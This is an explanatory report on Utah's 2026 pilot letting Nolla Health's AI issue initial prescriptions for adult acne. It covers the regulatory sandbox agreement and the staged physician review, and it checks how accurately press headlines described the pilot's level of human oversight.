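# Utah's AI acne-prescription pilot with Nolla Health: how the press described it and how doctors reacted

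## What did Utah allow Nolla Health's AI to do?

On 5 October 2026 the digital health company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized a one-year pilot in which the company's AI writes prescriptions for adults with mild to moderate acne. In the United States, state law determines who may write prescriptions: physicians and, depending on the state, nurse practitioners and some other licensed clinicians. Software holds no license, so an AI system ordinarily only drafts a prescription for a clinician to sign. The pilot is part of a Utah program that relaxes such rules for individual companies for a limited time, so that officials can see how an AI product performs with real users.

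The pilot covers initial prescriptions, the first a patient receives for a condition. For a new acne patient, the software has to determine what the problem is and which drug suits it, without a clinician's earlier judgment to rely on. Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, test AI on renewals, which are further supplies of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Fierce Healthcare covered that pilot in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

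Nolla's pilot was one of several that became public at the same time. State officials held a news conference on 5 October about a group of health AI agreements signed by University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, counted three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans or medication without human review. The other two are from August AI, whose app will authorize routine refills, and Expect Fitness, whose online program will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

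### The company and its app

Nolla Health is the trade name of Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary, Magic Health Services, LLC. The company is based in New York and was selling AI-assisted acne care before the Utah pilot. In a press release about new capital to expand its US operations, it advertised an acne app in more than 40 states at $59 a month, with clinicians overseeing diagnosis and prescriptions. The Utah pilot is new because in its later stages a prescription can go out before any clinician has looked at it.

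The app in the pilot is Nolla Derm. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quoted at length from Nolla's blog post introducing the program. Utah residents aged 18 and over can use the app for $4.99 a month, which the company describes as a discounted rate. Nolla said it started with acne because the condition is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence." Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, gave a more practical reason in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. He said that topical drugs, which are applied to the skin, treat mild to moderate acne quite well.

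### The sandbox and the agreement

The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in May 2024. The office studies how people in Utah use AI and recommends changes to state law. It can also make agreements that adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The scheme's name in statute is the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program, but the office calls it the AI Sandbox. "Regulatory sandbox" is the usual term for a scheme in which a state suspends certain rules, on conditions, so that a company can test a product. Zach Boyd, the office's director, described the arrangement to Fierce Healthcare as a "temporary custom regulated environment" that lasts one to three years.

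Each company in the sandbox has its own regulatory mitigation agreement, which Utah Code defines as an agreement that permits a participant to use AI technology despite a law or rule that might impede that use. The state can relax a rule without fully exempting the company from it. For example, it may give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty applies, or lower the civil fines during the test. It may also set conditions to fit the technology, including safeguards and reporting duties.

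Licensing is the obvious obstacle for Nolla. Utah ordinarily requires a state license to practice medicine, as KSL pointed out, and medical practice includes examining patients and choosing drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the Division of Professional Licensing and the two Magic Health companies therefore includes the agency that enforces Utah's licensing laws. Boyd told KSL that members of the state's medical licensing board also helped develop the pilot.

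Schedule A of the agreement specifies the legal relief. Schedule B contains Nolla's final proposal and its safety protocol, and the main text obliges Nolla to follow both. The relief covers only the services in the proposal, but the company has plans beyond adult acne. Fadul told KSL that Nolla was exploring birth control, hoped one day to treat acne patients from the age of 13, and saw promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Under the present contract, each of these would need a written amendment to the proposal, signed by every party. The parties could loosen or tighten the safety protocol during the year in the same way, without any new law.

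Nolla must still follow all federal, state and local law that the agreement does not expressly waive. If a relevant law changes during the pilot, the office may require an amendment, and the agreement ends if the two sides cannot agree on one. Under the agreement, Utah does not endorse Nolla's technology, and Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

Several obligations concern patient data, which include facial photographs and medical histories. Nolla may not sell, lease or license user data or health information to anyone. It may share data with hosting providers working on its behalf, pharmacies and treating clinicians who need the data to fill a prescription or give care, the state, and outside auditors whom the office has vetted. It may also disclose data when the law requires it or the patient asks. Individual records sent to outside validators must have identifying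 details removed. If the app advertises a product to a Utah user, Nolla must clearly label the advertisement and disclose any business tie to the seller.

### From download to prescription

A patient who downloads Nolla Derm verifies their identity, gives informed consent and fills in a questionnaire on basic health information and family history. The patient then scans their face from five angles with their phone. The software analyzes the images, maps the skin and produces a treatment plan, along with an initial prescription if it determines that one is appropriate. The company says the process takes 10 to 15 minutes.

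ASCO AI in Oncology reported that, according to the company, the software can choose only among previously approved treatment pathways, based on facial images and structured clinical data. Even if this restriction works as Nolla describes, the software can still choose the wrong pathway or mistake another skin condition for acne, and a reviewing physician would have to catch those errors.

The AI may issue first prescriptions and refills, but only for topical treatments. The pilot excludes severe acne and all oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects.

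Some cases are escalated from the AI to a human clinician. For example, Fadul told KSL that his team takes over when a patient needs something other than a topical drug, or has started treatment but isn't getting the results they want. The app uses weekly check-ins to find patients whose treatment isn't giving them those results. Patients can also reach clinicians themselves by telehealth around the clock, and the company says they can message a licensed physician at any time at no extra cost.

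If a patient's case stays on the automated path, the prescription goes to a local pharmacy or directly to the patient. How soon it goes and whether a doctor sees it first depend on when the patient joined the pilot.

### Three stages of physician review

Nolla divides the pilot into three stages, and physicians do less of the checking at each successive stage. ABC News quoted the figures below from the company's announcement.

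| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Three | No limit reported | A physician checks a 10% sample of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | None reported |

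Stage one uses prior review, which means the AI only recommends a prescription and a physician must approve it before it takes effect. The first hundred patients may get a treatment plan within 15 minutes, but they cannot get the drug until two doctors approve it. Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is on the physician team that oversees the pilot.

In stage two, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews every case afterward, which is called retrospective review. The physician can correct a mistaken prescription but can no longer stop it from reaching the patient. If reviews are weekly, a patient could use an unsuitable cream for several days before anyone noticed. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reported daily reviews in stage two and weekly reviews in stage three.

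In stage three, physicians still review prescriptions after the fact, but only a sample of them. If a patient's treatment goes smoothly, there is roughly a one in ten chance that a physician will ever examine the prescription. Cases with a side effect or an escalation always get a review, so the scheme depends heavily on patients reporting problems or the app detecting them at a check-in. If a misdiagnosed patient feels no ill effect and stops using the app, a doctor might never learn of the mistake.

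According to the company's announcement, Nolla must meet safety targets and then get written approval from the state before it can move from one stage to the next. Two of the targets are public. The AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians, which measures how often the reviewing doctors accept its recommendations, not whether patients' skin improves. There must also have been no adverse events (harms to patients) that count as serious under the pilot's rules. The announcement introduces these targets with the word "including", which suggests that there are others.

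Accounts differ slightly on how many patients stage two covers. ABC News reported "up to 500 patients", which could include the first 100. Fadul told KSL that it covers the "next approximately 500 patients" after the first hundred. His version is more specific and is consistent with ABC's wording, so stage two probably covers 500 additional patients, bringing the total for the first two stages to about 600.

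The state has confirmed only some of these details. The one-year term, the duty to follow the safety protocol and the rules on data come from the signed contract. Boyd told KSL that his office has an oversight and deployment plan and that Nolla sends it monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. The Utah Department of Commerce has also announced partnerships with third-party evaluators for its sandbox pilots. But the patient numbers, the review intervals, the minimum durations and the 95% target all come from Nolla or its chief medical advisor. Their source is no reason to think them wrong, because a company that publicly misdescribed the terms of its own contract would be taking a large risk with the agency that can end its pilot. Still, even accounts close to the company disagree on whether reviews are daily or weekly.

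### Where the pilot stands

The twelve months run from the contract's Commencement Date, which Nolla sets by making the AI available to customers and notifying the office in writing that it has done so. That date was probably Monday 5 October 2026. KSL reported that the pilot began that day, and ASCO AI in Oncology gave the end date as 5 October 2027. ASCO AI in Oncology also wrote that Nolla had launched the pilot in September, which does not fit that end date and may refer to an earlier step, such as the signing of the agreement.

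Counting from 5 October, Nolla's published schedule allows stage two to start no earlier than 2 November 2026, after a four-week minimum, and stage three no earlier than 28 December, after eight more weeks. The press accounts that describe the stages date from 6 to 8 October, when the pilot was in stage one, so they don't show whether the state had approved the move to stage two by early December. If the pilot clears each stage in the minimum time, sample review would start after twelve weeks and apply for the remaining forty, about three quarters of the year.

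## Does the AI prescribe "without any human in the chain"?

No. In the pilot's first stage, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In later stages, the AI prescribes before any doctor has looked, and physicians review the prescriptions afterward, at first all of them and then only a sample.

The phrase "without any human in the chain" has no known original source, so attributing it to any outlet would be unfair. Several outlets published similar wordings in October and November 2026, some of which conflict with the review rules described in the same articles.

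### The wordings that outlets used

Bloomberg published one of the strongest versions of this claim on 5 October, the day of Nolla's announcement. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) links to the Bloomberg story, whose web address ends with the words "in Utah without doctors". News sites usually build an address from the headline, so the headline was probably similar.

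TechSpot, a technology news site, used "without direct human oversight" in its headline and opening paragraph on 6 October. The same day, the American Bazaar published *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), which links to a Gizmodo story whose URL describes an "AI-only" examination and prescription process. That wording is about as close as the October coverage comes to the disputed phrase.

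Writers had already used similar language about Doctronic's renewal pilot. In *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, an Ars Technica story from 7 January, Mole (2026) wrote that AI could prescribe refills "without direct human oversight", the same words TechSpot used nine months later. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, uses "without human intervention". But IT Brief UK reported that physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class in that pilot too. The disputed phrase could be a loose paraphrase of any of these wordings.

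Other outlets emphasized the doctors' role. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication for hospital executives, covered the announcement on 5 October in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Its summary described the AI as writing prescriptions "under physician oversight". ASCO AI in Oncology traced the same description to Nolla's press release, so the framing was the company's own. WRKO-AM 680's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026) has "phased physician oversight", which is more accurate because it shows that the oversight changes.

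An outlet could also change its emphasis within days. On 9 October, the same Becker's reporter covered Utah's health AI pilots as a group in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The title describes the software as a physician, whereas the earlier summary described a doctor overseeing it.

### Four meanings of "without a doctor"

"Without a doctor" could mean that the patient doesn't visit an office, that no doctor approves the prescription in advance, that no doctor ever reviews it, or that the patient can't reach a doctor at all. Which of these are true depends on the stage.

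| Claim | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No office visit | True | True | True |
| No prior review | False: two physicians must approve | True, unless the AI escalates the case | True, unless the AI escalates the case |
| No review at all | False | False: a physician checks every case afterward | True for most prescriptions without a reported problem |
| No physician available | False | False | False |

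The pilot requires no office visit at any stage, but neither does ordinary telehealth, in which a clinician assesses the patient remotely and signs the prescription. Nolla's acne service ran through an app before the pilot. On 6 October, KSL precisely described the treatment as "without an in-person visit with a doctor".

The claim that **no human reviews a prescription before it is issued** describes what is new about the pilot. It is false in stage one. From stage two, it is true unless the AI escalates the case, in which case a human still decides first. According to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (Responsibility2nd, 2026), a Ground News summary that a user reposted on the Free Republic forum, the system must hand over a case when it cannot "confidently select a treatment". That rule only covers cases where the system is uncertain. If it is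 confident and wrong, the prescription goes out and a physician finds the mistake later, if at all.

The claim that prescriptions get no human review at all is false in stages one and two, when a physician looks at every case. It is true of most prescriptions in stage three, because the routine check covers only a sample, which TechSpot reported as "at least 10%".

A patient's chance of having a prescription reviewed by a physician also depends on how Nolla counts refills. If each refill is a separate prescription and the sample is random, a patient with three prescriptions has a 27% chance that a physician will review at least one of them (1 − 0.9³), and a patient with six has a 47% chance. But reviewing a later refill does little for a patient who was misdiagnosed at the start.

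The claim that no physician is available is false if the service works as advertised, because Nolla promises that patients can message licensed physicians at every stage. Access is still a weaker protection than review, because the patient has to suspect a problem and ask. Someone who believes a mild rash is part of the treatment might never send a message.

"Any human in the chain" is broader than any of these claims because it includes people who aren't doctors. The contract from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides for licensed pharmacists to fill the prescriptions. A pharmacist may notice a drug conflict or an odd instruction, but would not normally see the face scan and so couldn't tell whether the app had mistaken another condition for acne. Humans also exercised judgment earlier in the process. TechSpot reported that the software chooses from a list of eight approved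 treatments, and ASCO AI in Oncology reported that practicing physicians and dermatologists outside the company reviewed the program's design. The phrase is therefore literally false even in stage three, but that stage does allow a patient to get a first prescription that no clinician ever checks against the patient's face or history.

### What was true on the day each story appeared

If the pilot began on 5 October, the earliest possible dates are 2 November for stage two and 28 December for stage three.

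All the October stories compared here appeared between 5 and 9 October, during the pilot's first five days. In that period, two physicians had to approve each prescription before the patient could get the drug. "Without doctors" was therefore wrong at the time, although patients did not have to visit an office.

The September launch date in ASCO AI in Oncology's article appears to be wrong. It conflicts with the article's own end date, and on 7 October ABC News described the three stages as still to come. The date matters here because, if the app had opened to Utah patients on 1 September, the four-week minimum would have expired on 29 September, before any of these stories appeared.

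*AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) was published by the health news service HealthDay on 4 November, two days after the earliest possible start of stage two. This makes it harder to tell whether the AI was issuing prescriptions directly by then. It was possible, but only if Nolla had finished stage one in almost the minimum time and got the state's approval without delay, and the October announcements don't establish that this happened. The headline was true either way, because patients needed no visit in either stage, but the subheading, which says the app sends prescriptions "straight to pharmacies", would have been true only if stage two had begun.

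Stage three was still at least seven weeks away on that date. Under Nolla's published schedule, sample review could not have replaced full review in October or November. Physicians either had to approve each prescription the AI produced in those months first or were due to check it afterward.

WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) made the opposite error to Bloomberg's. The article, a Texas radio station's version of a story that appears to come from the Dallas Express, reported on 6 October that "Doctors must still review every case." That was correct on the day, and under the published schedule it would stay correct until at least 28 December. But it is wrong as a description of the whole pilot, because the review requirement is due to end while the pilot is still running.

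### How the coverage compares

The table lists the main accounts by date. The last column compares each one with Nolla's stage rules on the day of publication and over the rest of the pilot.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Headline or summary wording | What it reported about physicians | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 5 October | "without doctors" (web address) | TechSpot, which drew on this story, reported physician checks in all three stages | Wrong on the day, except about visits; closer to the truth from stage two |
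| Bruce, Becker's | 5 October | "under physician oversight" | Three stages of physician review | Correct, but the phrase alone hides the end of prior review |
| TechSpot | 6 October | "without direct human oversight" | Doctors review the first 100 beforehand, the next 400 weekly, then at least 10% monthly | Headline wrong on the day; the body has the right sequence |
| Sunil, American Bazaar | 6 October | "without a doctor" | Doctors stay involved for the first 100, then review afterward, then check a sample | Headline misleading on the day; the body has the right sequence |
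| KSL | 6 October | "lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments" | Review before release for 100 patients, afterward for about 500, then less rigorous oversight | Accurate, with no figure for the last stage |
| Vaidya, Healthcare Dive | 6 October | "could ultimately" provide medications "without human review" | The summary makes the lack of review a future possibility | Right about timing; too strong for stage three, where some review continues |
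| WBAP, apparently from the Dallas Express | 6 October | "Doctors must still review every case" | Every case gets a review | Correct on the day; false in stage three |
| ABC News | 7 October | "AI-powered prescriptions" | Two physicians approve first, then one checks every case, then a 10% sample | The most complete account, based on the company's description |
| ASCO AI in Oncology | 8 October | "AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions" | One physician approves first, then daily review, then weekly review of a sample | Right sequence; several details differ from the company's |
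| Vohnoutka, HealthDay | 4 November | "Without A Doctor's Visit" | Prescriptions go "straight to pharmacies" | Headline correct; "straight" correct only if stage two had begun |

The clearest conflict between a headline and its article is at TechSpot. The opening paragraph says Nolla is about to offer AI prescriptions "without direct human oversight". A few paragraphs later, the article says doctors must review the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy, which is direct oversight. It then describes the program as eventually "fully automated", even though a doctor would still review a share of the prescriptions every month.

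The American Bazaar's headline is easier to defend, since a pilot can allow something that hasn't started yet. Its article also says that the program "will not be fully automated immediately" and that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. A reader who saw only the headline on 6 October would still have misunderstood how Utah patients were getting their acne drugs.

The Ground News summary on Free Republic first describes Nolla's AI as issuing prescriptions "without prior human review", then reports a few sentences later that two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The title above it goes further, using the phrase "without Doctors". The URL of the Ground News page behind the post contains a much more restrained headline from a local television story, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). FOX 13's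 own summary of that story described the pilots as a test of whether technology could expand access "without replacing human medical judgement". A forum post is weak evidence about the pilot, but this one is a fair example of how qualifications get lost as a story spreads.

KSL's page has a milder case. The reporter wrote that patients needed no "in-person visit with a doctor". KSL used a language model to help produce the key takeaways above the article, and editors reviewed them. In those takeaways, the phrase became "without doctor visits". The shorter phrase doesn't distinguish office visits from video visits with a clinician, which Nolla offers.

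ABC News' original headline called Nolla, which is based in New York, a Utah medical company. On the evening of 7 October, ABC News changed the headline to *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The change dropped that description and had nothing to do with physicians.

### Where the reports disagree about review

The outlets agree on the order of the stages but disagree on several details, and some of the disagreements matter more than others.

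Press reports differ on how many physicians review each prescription in stage one. ABC News quoted Nolla's statement that two licensed physicians "independently review and approve" each one, while ASCO AI in Oncology reported that "a licensed physician" does so. The direct quotation is better evidence, and the Ground News summary also mentions two physicians. The difference could affect safety. If each reviewer missed one in ten wrong prescriptions, adding a second reviewer would reduce the number that got through from ten in a hundred to one, provided the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. The real gain is probably smaller, because both physicians look at the same photographs and questionnaire, and a misleading image could fool both.

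ASCO AI in Oncology reported daily reviews for stage two, which is compatible with the company's "at least weekly" because daily reviews also meet a weekly minimum. The two accounts of stage three could also be consistent, if weekly batches add up to the monthly 10%. The safety protocol's requirement is what matters for patients, because a company can drop a voluntary daily check when it gets busy.

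Sources differ on whether stage two covers 400 patients or about 500. TechSpot reported that it covers "the next 400 patients", which would make the "up to 500" in Nolla's announcement a running total. The American Bazaar also treated it as one. Fadul's figure of about 500 additional patients comes from inside the company, but it was an approximation given in an interview. TechSpot's figure is more exact but second-hand, so the total is less certain than Fadul's account alone suggests. At most, the difference is about 100 patients who would get full review rather than sample review.

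Prior review ends at the first threshold, which TechSpot and the American Bazaar reported as 100 prescriptions and ABC News, KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology reported as 100 patients. The two are the same only if each patient gets a single prescription. If refills count, prior review could end after 50 patients with two prescriptions each. Under Nolla's wording, as ABC News reported it, the threshold counts patients, and two physicians approve "every AI-generated prescription" for them. The patient threshold is both stricter and better supported.

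The claim that no human was involved is wrong whichever of the conflicting figures are right, because physicians approve the first group's prescriptions in advance and check the second group's afterward.

### The best case for each framing

The case for "without doctors" is that it describes what Nolla asked Utah to allow. Apps that help a doctor choose a prescription already existed, and Nolla needed no sandbox to have physicians sign off on acne drugs. It needed the state's help to let the AI issue prescriptions by itself. Nolla also designed prior review to be temporary. If each stage takes the minimum time, prior review applies for four of the pilot's 52 weeks, and the AI issues prescriptions directly for the other 48. The share of patients who get prior review could be even smaller. If 2,000 people signed up over the year, a doctor would approve treatment in advance for only 5% of them.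 An editor could reasonably treat a safeguard for the first 100 patients as a detail and focus on its removal.

The word "now" in Bloomberg's web address weakens this defense. On 5 October, Utah had agreed to a sequence of stages, but Nolla still had to meet the conditions for leaving stage one before the AI could issue prescriptions without prior review.

"Under physician oversight" is more accurate, because it is true in every stage. In stage one it may even be an understatement, since an ordinary acne prescription needs one clinician's decision and Nolla's first patients get two independent reviews on top of the software's assessment. But "oversight" can mean anything from two doctors who can stop a prescription to one doctor who looks at a tenth of last month's prescriptions. Most patients would probably take it to mean that a doctor had approved their own treatment, which would usually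 be false from stage two onward.

"Without a doctor's visit" is the safest of the short descriptions because it will stay true at every later stage. It is also the least informative, and a reader could easily mistake the pilot for another telehealth service. Healthcare Dive's "could ultimately" better conveys that the largest reduction in human review was still in the future, a point most headlines missed. Its wording would have been fully accurate for Nolla if it had referred to medication without *prior* review.

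## Did Utah "approve" the AI, was it the first, and does it replace doctors?

Utah approved a supervised test of Nolla's software, not the software itself. This is probably the first U.S. test in which a state lets AI issue initial prescriptions, though Utah had already let another company's AI renew existing ones. The app replaces an office visit and, from stage two, one task that a clinician would otherwise do, but it does not replace the medical profession.

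### What Utah approved

On 5 October, Bruce reported in Becker's Hospital Review that Utah "approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions". Three days later, an iHeartRadio story on the website of the Salt Lake City station ROCK 106.7 said Nolla had "received approval", and its summary called the pilot "state-approved".

The contract appears to contradict both. In it, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy grants Nolla "regulatory mitigation only" and states that this is not "an endorsement or approval" by the state or any of its political subdivisions of Nolla's use of AI.

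State officials have used the word "approved" inconsistently. On its FAQ page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says repeatedly that joining the sandbox does not mean approval, but it also answers a question about "Utah-approved pilots". *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a January press release from the Utah Department of Commerce, called Doctronic's renewal pilot the country's "first state-approved program" of its type.

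These statements are compatible if approving a pilot means letting it go ahead, which Utah did. According to the office's FAQ page, a pilot can proceed only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. Before that, outside clinicians assess the evidence, the risks to patients and the proposed safeguards. A working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board also gives feedback, and most applicants have to revise their proposals several times. "Approved" is therefore fair in the sense that a university approves a clinical study. Reviewers found the plan good enough to try, on conditions, before anyone knew the results.

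The word "approve" is misleading if readers take it to mean that Utah found the AI safe and effective. That reading is understandable in medicine, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only after judging the evidence on both points. Utah's office instead describes its sandbox as a "proving ground" for making sure that AI tools are safe and effective, so it treats both as unproven. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

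A headline can avoid the problem by naming what the state approved. Bruce's headline accurately says that Utah approved a pilot. *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals* (Pennic, 2026) says that Utah approved the system, which the office expressly denies doing in any of its pilots. "Authorized" is safer than either wording, and WBAP used it in its summary.

The contract also allows Nolla to discuss the pilot publicly, but the company's advertising, media and promotional materials may not imply that the state or the office endorses Nolla or its technology. Factual statements don't count as implying endorsement. According to ABC News, Nolla said that a state regulator had authorized the pilot and that the company had worked with the office beforehand. Both statements are factual, so they appear to comply.

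The clause binds only Nolla, so a radio station can call the pilot "state-approved" without breaching it. If Nolla used the same phrase in an advertisement, it could argue that the phrase was factual, since state officials had used it about Doctronic. But an advertisement saying Utah had approved the *app* would come very close to what the contract forbids.

### Two "firsts" in one year

Outlets had already reported in January that Utah was the first state to let AI prescribe. Gizmodo's *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication*, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) were all about Doctronic, whose pilot covers only renewals. The description also appeared in the medical journal JAMA, where *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) examined Doctronic's system.

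The January headlines were true, because a clinician who authorizes a renewal is prescribing, but they were so broad that they seemed to leave nothing for a later pilot to do first. They omitted that medical professionals still had to issue the initial prescriptions, which the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) reported at the time.

In Utah's renewal pilots, only a licensed physician can write a new prescription or change a drug's dose or how often a patient takes it. October's pilot with Nolla removed that limit for acne. The office classes it separately, as a care pathway pilot, in which the AI evaluates a patient's initial symptoms, grades the condition by a fixed protocol and recommends treatment. Expect Fitness is in the same category but provides exercise plans, so Nolla's is the only care pathway pilot that involves drugs. The office acknowledges that starting a treatment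 "carries higher clinical responsibility" than continuing one.

In a carefully worded claim reported by ABC News, Nolla said its pilot was the first in the US that a state regulator had authorized to let AI issue initial prescriptions. The claim would be wrong if it covered all prescriptions, because Doctronic's pilot came earlier. It would also be premature to say that Nolla's AI already issues prescriptions on its own, because physicians still approve every one in stage one.

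No independent body has certified this "first", but the available evidence supports it. Refills were the first clinical use of AI that Utah's office authorized. In January, Gizmodo reported that Utah was the only state offering even AI renewals. Utah's next prescribing pilot, which PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* dated to April, covered renewals of psychiatric drugs. An earlier pilot in another state would therefore have had to start between January and October. This is possible, since the Utah Department of Commerce noted in January that Arizona and Texas already had AI sandboxes and that Wyoming was preparing one. But none of the October stories mentions such a pilot.

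| Claim | Source | Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" | Utah Department of Commerce | 6 January | Limited to refills and well supported |
| "First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication" | Gizmodo | January | Defensible, but leaves out that the pilot covered only renewals |
| "first US state to test AI prescriptions" | Semafor | 7 January | Defensible, with the same omission |
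| "1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" | Bruce | 5 October | Probably right about what Utah authorized |
| First state to let AI "examine patients and prescribe medication" | TechSpot | 6 October | Probably right, because Doctronic's AI doesn't diagnose new conditions |
| First US pilot with a state regulator's authorization for AI to issue initial prescriptions | Nolla, reported by ABC News | 7 October | The most precise version, and probably right |

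The title of the Free Republic forum post goes further than any of these, crediting Utah with the "World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions". Nolla's claim was only about the United States. A worldwide claim would require checking how other countries regulate prescribing, and none of the October accounts compared here cites such a check, so the claim is unsupported.

### A task, a visit or a profession

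TechSpot made the boldest claim about replacement, describing Utah in its opening paragraph as becoming "the first state to replace a doctor with an AI". The article ends more cautiously, suggesting that the pilot could be a first step toward AI replacing doctors, "or at least" treating less serious conditions. Other headlines described the software as a kind of doctor. Bruce wrote of Utah's "AI physician experiment", and PYMNTS of "AI Doctors".

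"Replace a doctor" can refer to a task, a visit or a profession, and the evidence is different for each.

The **task** is to decide whether a patient has mild or moderate acne, choose one of eight topical treatments and issue the prescription. The AI takes over the whole task only from stage two. In stage one, the first 100 patients require at least 200 physician decisions, compared with about 100 in ordinary telehealth. The real saving in physicians' time comes in stage three, when they review only a sample. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used this narrower sense in July when it asked, in an Associated Press story about Doctronic, whether AI was ready to take over "tasks that, until now, could only be performed by doctors".

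The pilot also replaces an office visit, but Nolla was doing that before Utah was involved. Nolla Health (2025) launched its US service with a press release inviting people to "ditch your dermatologist's waitlist". Patients of that service didn't have to visit an office, but a clinician still made the decision.

The pilot does not replace the medical profession. Under Utah's rules, every prescription in an authorized pilot is issued under the license of a human physician, who is the official prescriber. Physicians also handle escalated cases. The office says its agreements do not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession.

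Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has objected to that reasoning. In a comment on the Doctronic pilot that Sunil quoted again in October, Bressman said that "something that is not human" had in effect received a medical license, "whether or not we want to call it that." This is legally wrong, but it has some merit as a description of what the software does, because from stage two Nolla's AI will make decisions that state law ordinarily reserves for license holders. But Nolla's permission covers only one skin condition in adults for a year, whereas a doctor's license covers all of medicine. A state that licensed AI systems as providers in their own right would come much closer to replacing doctors. PYMNTS reported on state efforts to do this, which would require audits of systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision.

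Nolla Health says its AI complements doctors. In a press release about its enlarged medical advisory board, the company described a platform on which AI and physicians' expertise "work together". Speaking to KSL, Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, asked whether people with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, would want their dermatologists "busy seeing a lot of basic acne cases" instead of doing potentially lifesaving work.

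That argument is plausible, but it holds only if Nolla's users would otherwise have seen a dermatologist and the freed appointments would go to people with serious disease. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, made a different case in the announcement that Sunil quoted, saying AI will matter most when it helps people get care "they otherwise would not receive". Treating someone by app frees no time for melanoma if that person would never have seen a dermatologist. Nolla may well reach both groups, but the more its patients come from one group, the weaker the argument based on the other. The patient numbers and outcomes in Nolla's monthly reports to the state couldn't by themselves show whether dermatologists saw more cancer patients as a result.

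### How the wording spread

Most of the October coverage goes back to a press release and a blog post that Nolla published. The press release's web address contains the words "nation's first AI to issue initial prescriptions". The blog post supplied the phrase "AI-powered prescriptions" and the details of the three stages.

Bloomberg published its "without doctors" story the same day. TechSpot's 6 October article relies on Bloomberg for its description of the app. Either TechSpot or Bloomberg added the idea of replacing a doctor, which Nolla's quoted statements don't claim. The American Bazaar's article, also from 6 October, draws on Bloomberg, Gizmodo and the press release. It attributes the details of stage one to the press release but links to Gizmodo's story, so it may have taken them from Gizmodo.

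ABC News based its story on the blog post, and other outlets then copied or rewrote that story. ABC News dated its first version 12:28 p.m. Eastern time on 7 October and headlined it "Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'". Mid-Utah Radio, a local broadcaster, posted a copy with the same headline seven minutes later.

ABC News replaced that headline at 9:11 p.m. and explained in an editor's note that Nolla is based in New York City. It also changed "state authorization for a pilot program" in the opening sentence to "authorization for a pilot program in Utah". The later version still includes Nolla's statement about authorization by a state regulator, so ABC News was not backing away from the claim that the state had authorized the pilot.

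The iHeartRadio rewrite, which appeared on 8 October and links to ABC's story, only partly reflects the correction. Its first sentence calls Nolla "a health care company in Utah", and its second puts the company in New York City. More importantly, the rewrite changed ABC's "authorization" to "approval" and stated as fact that the pilot was the first of its kind, a claim ABC News had attributed to Nolla. That claim is probably true, but readers of the rewrite couldn't tell that it came from the company selling the product.

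iHeart put the same story on the websites of at least five stations: two in Salt Lake City and one each in Jackson, New Orleans and Augusta. A search would return these pages as separate results, which could make the "first" claim look well corroborated. All five are copies of one article, and its account of the pilot comes largely from ABC's summary of Nolla's blog post.

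## Why had doctors already objected to Utah's AI prescription pilots?

Doctors objected mainly because they regard renewing a prescription as a medical decision, and Utah had let software make it without first asking the state's medical licensing board. They were objecting chiefly to Doctronic's pilot, which the state announced on 6 January 2026, nine months before Nolla's. Legion Health's narrower pilot for psychiatric drugs drew similar criticism that spring. Some of the objections apply more strongly to Nolla because its AI also has to diagnose, though others hardly apply because acne creams are much safer than blood thinners.

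### How a Doctronic renewal works

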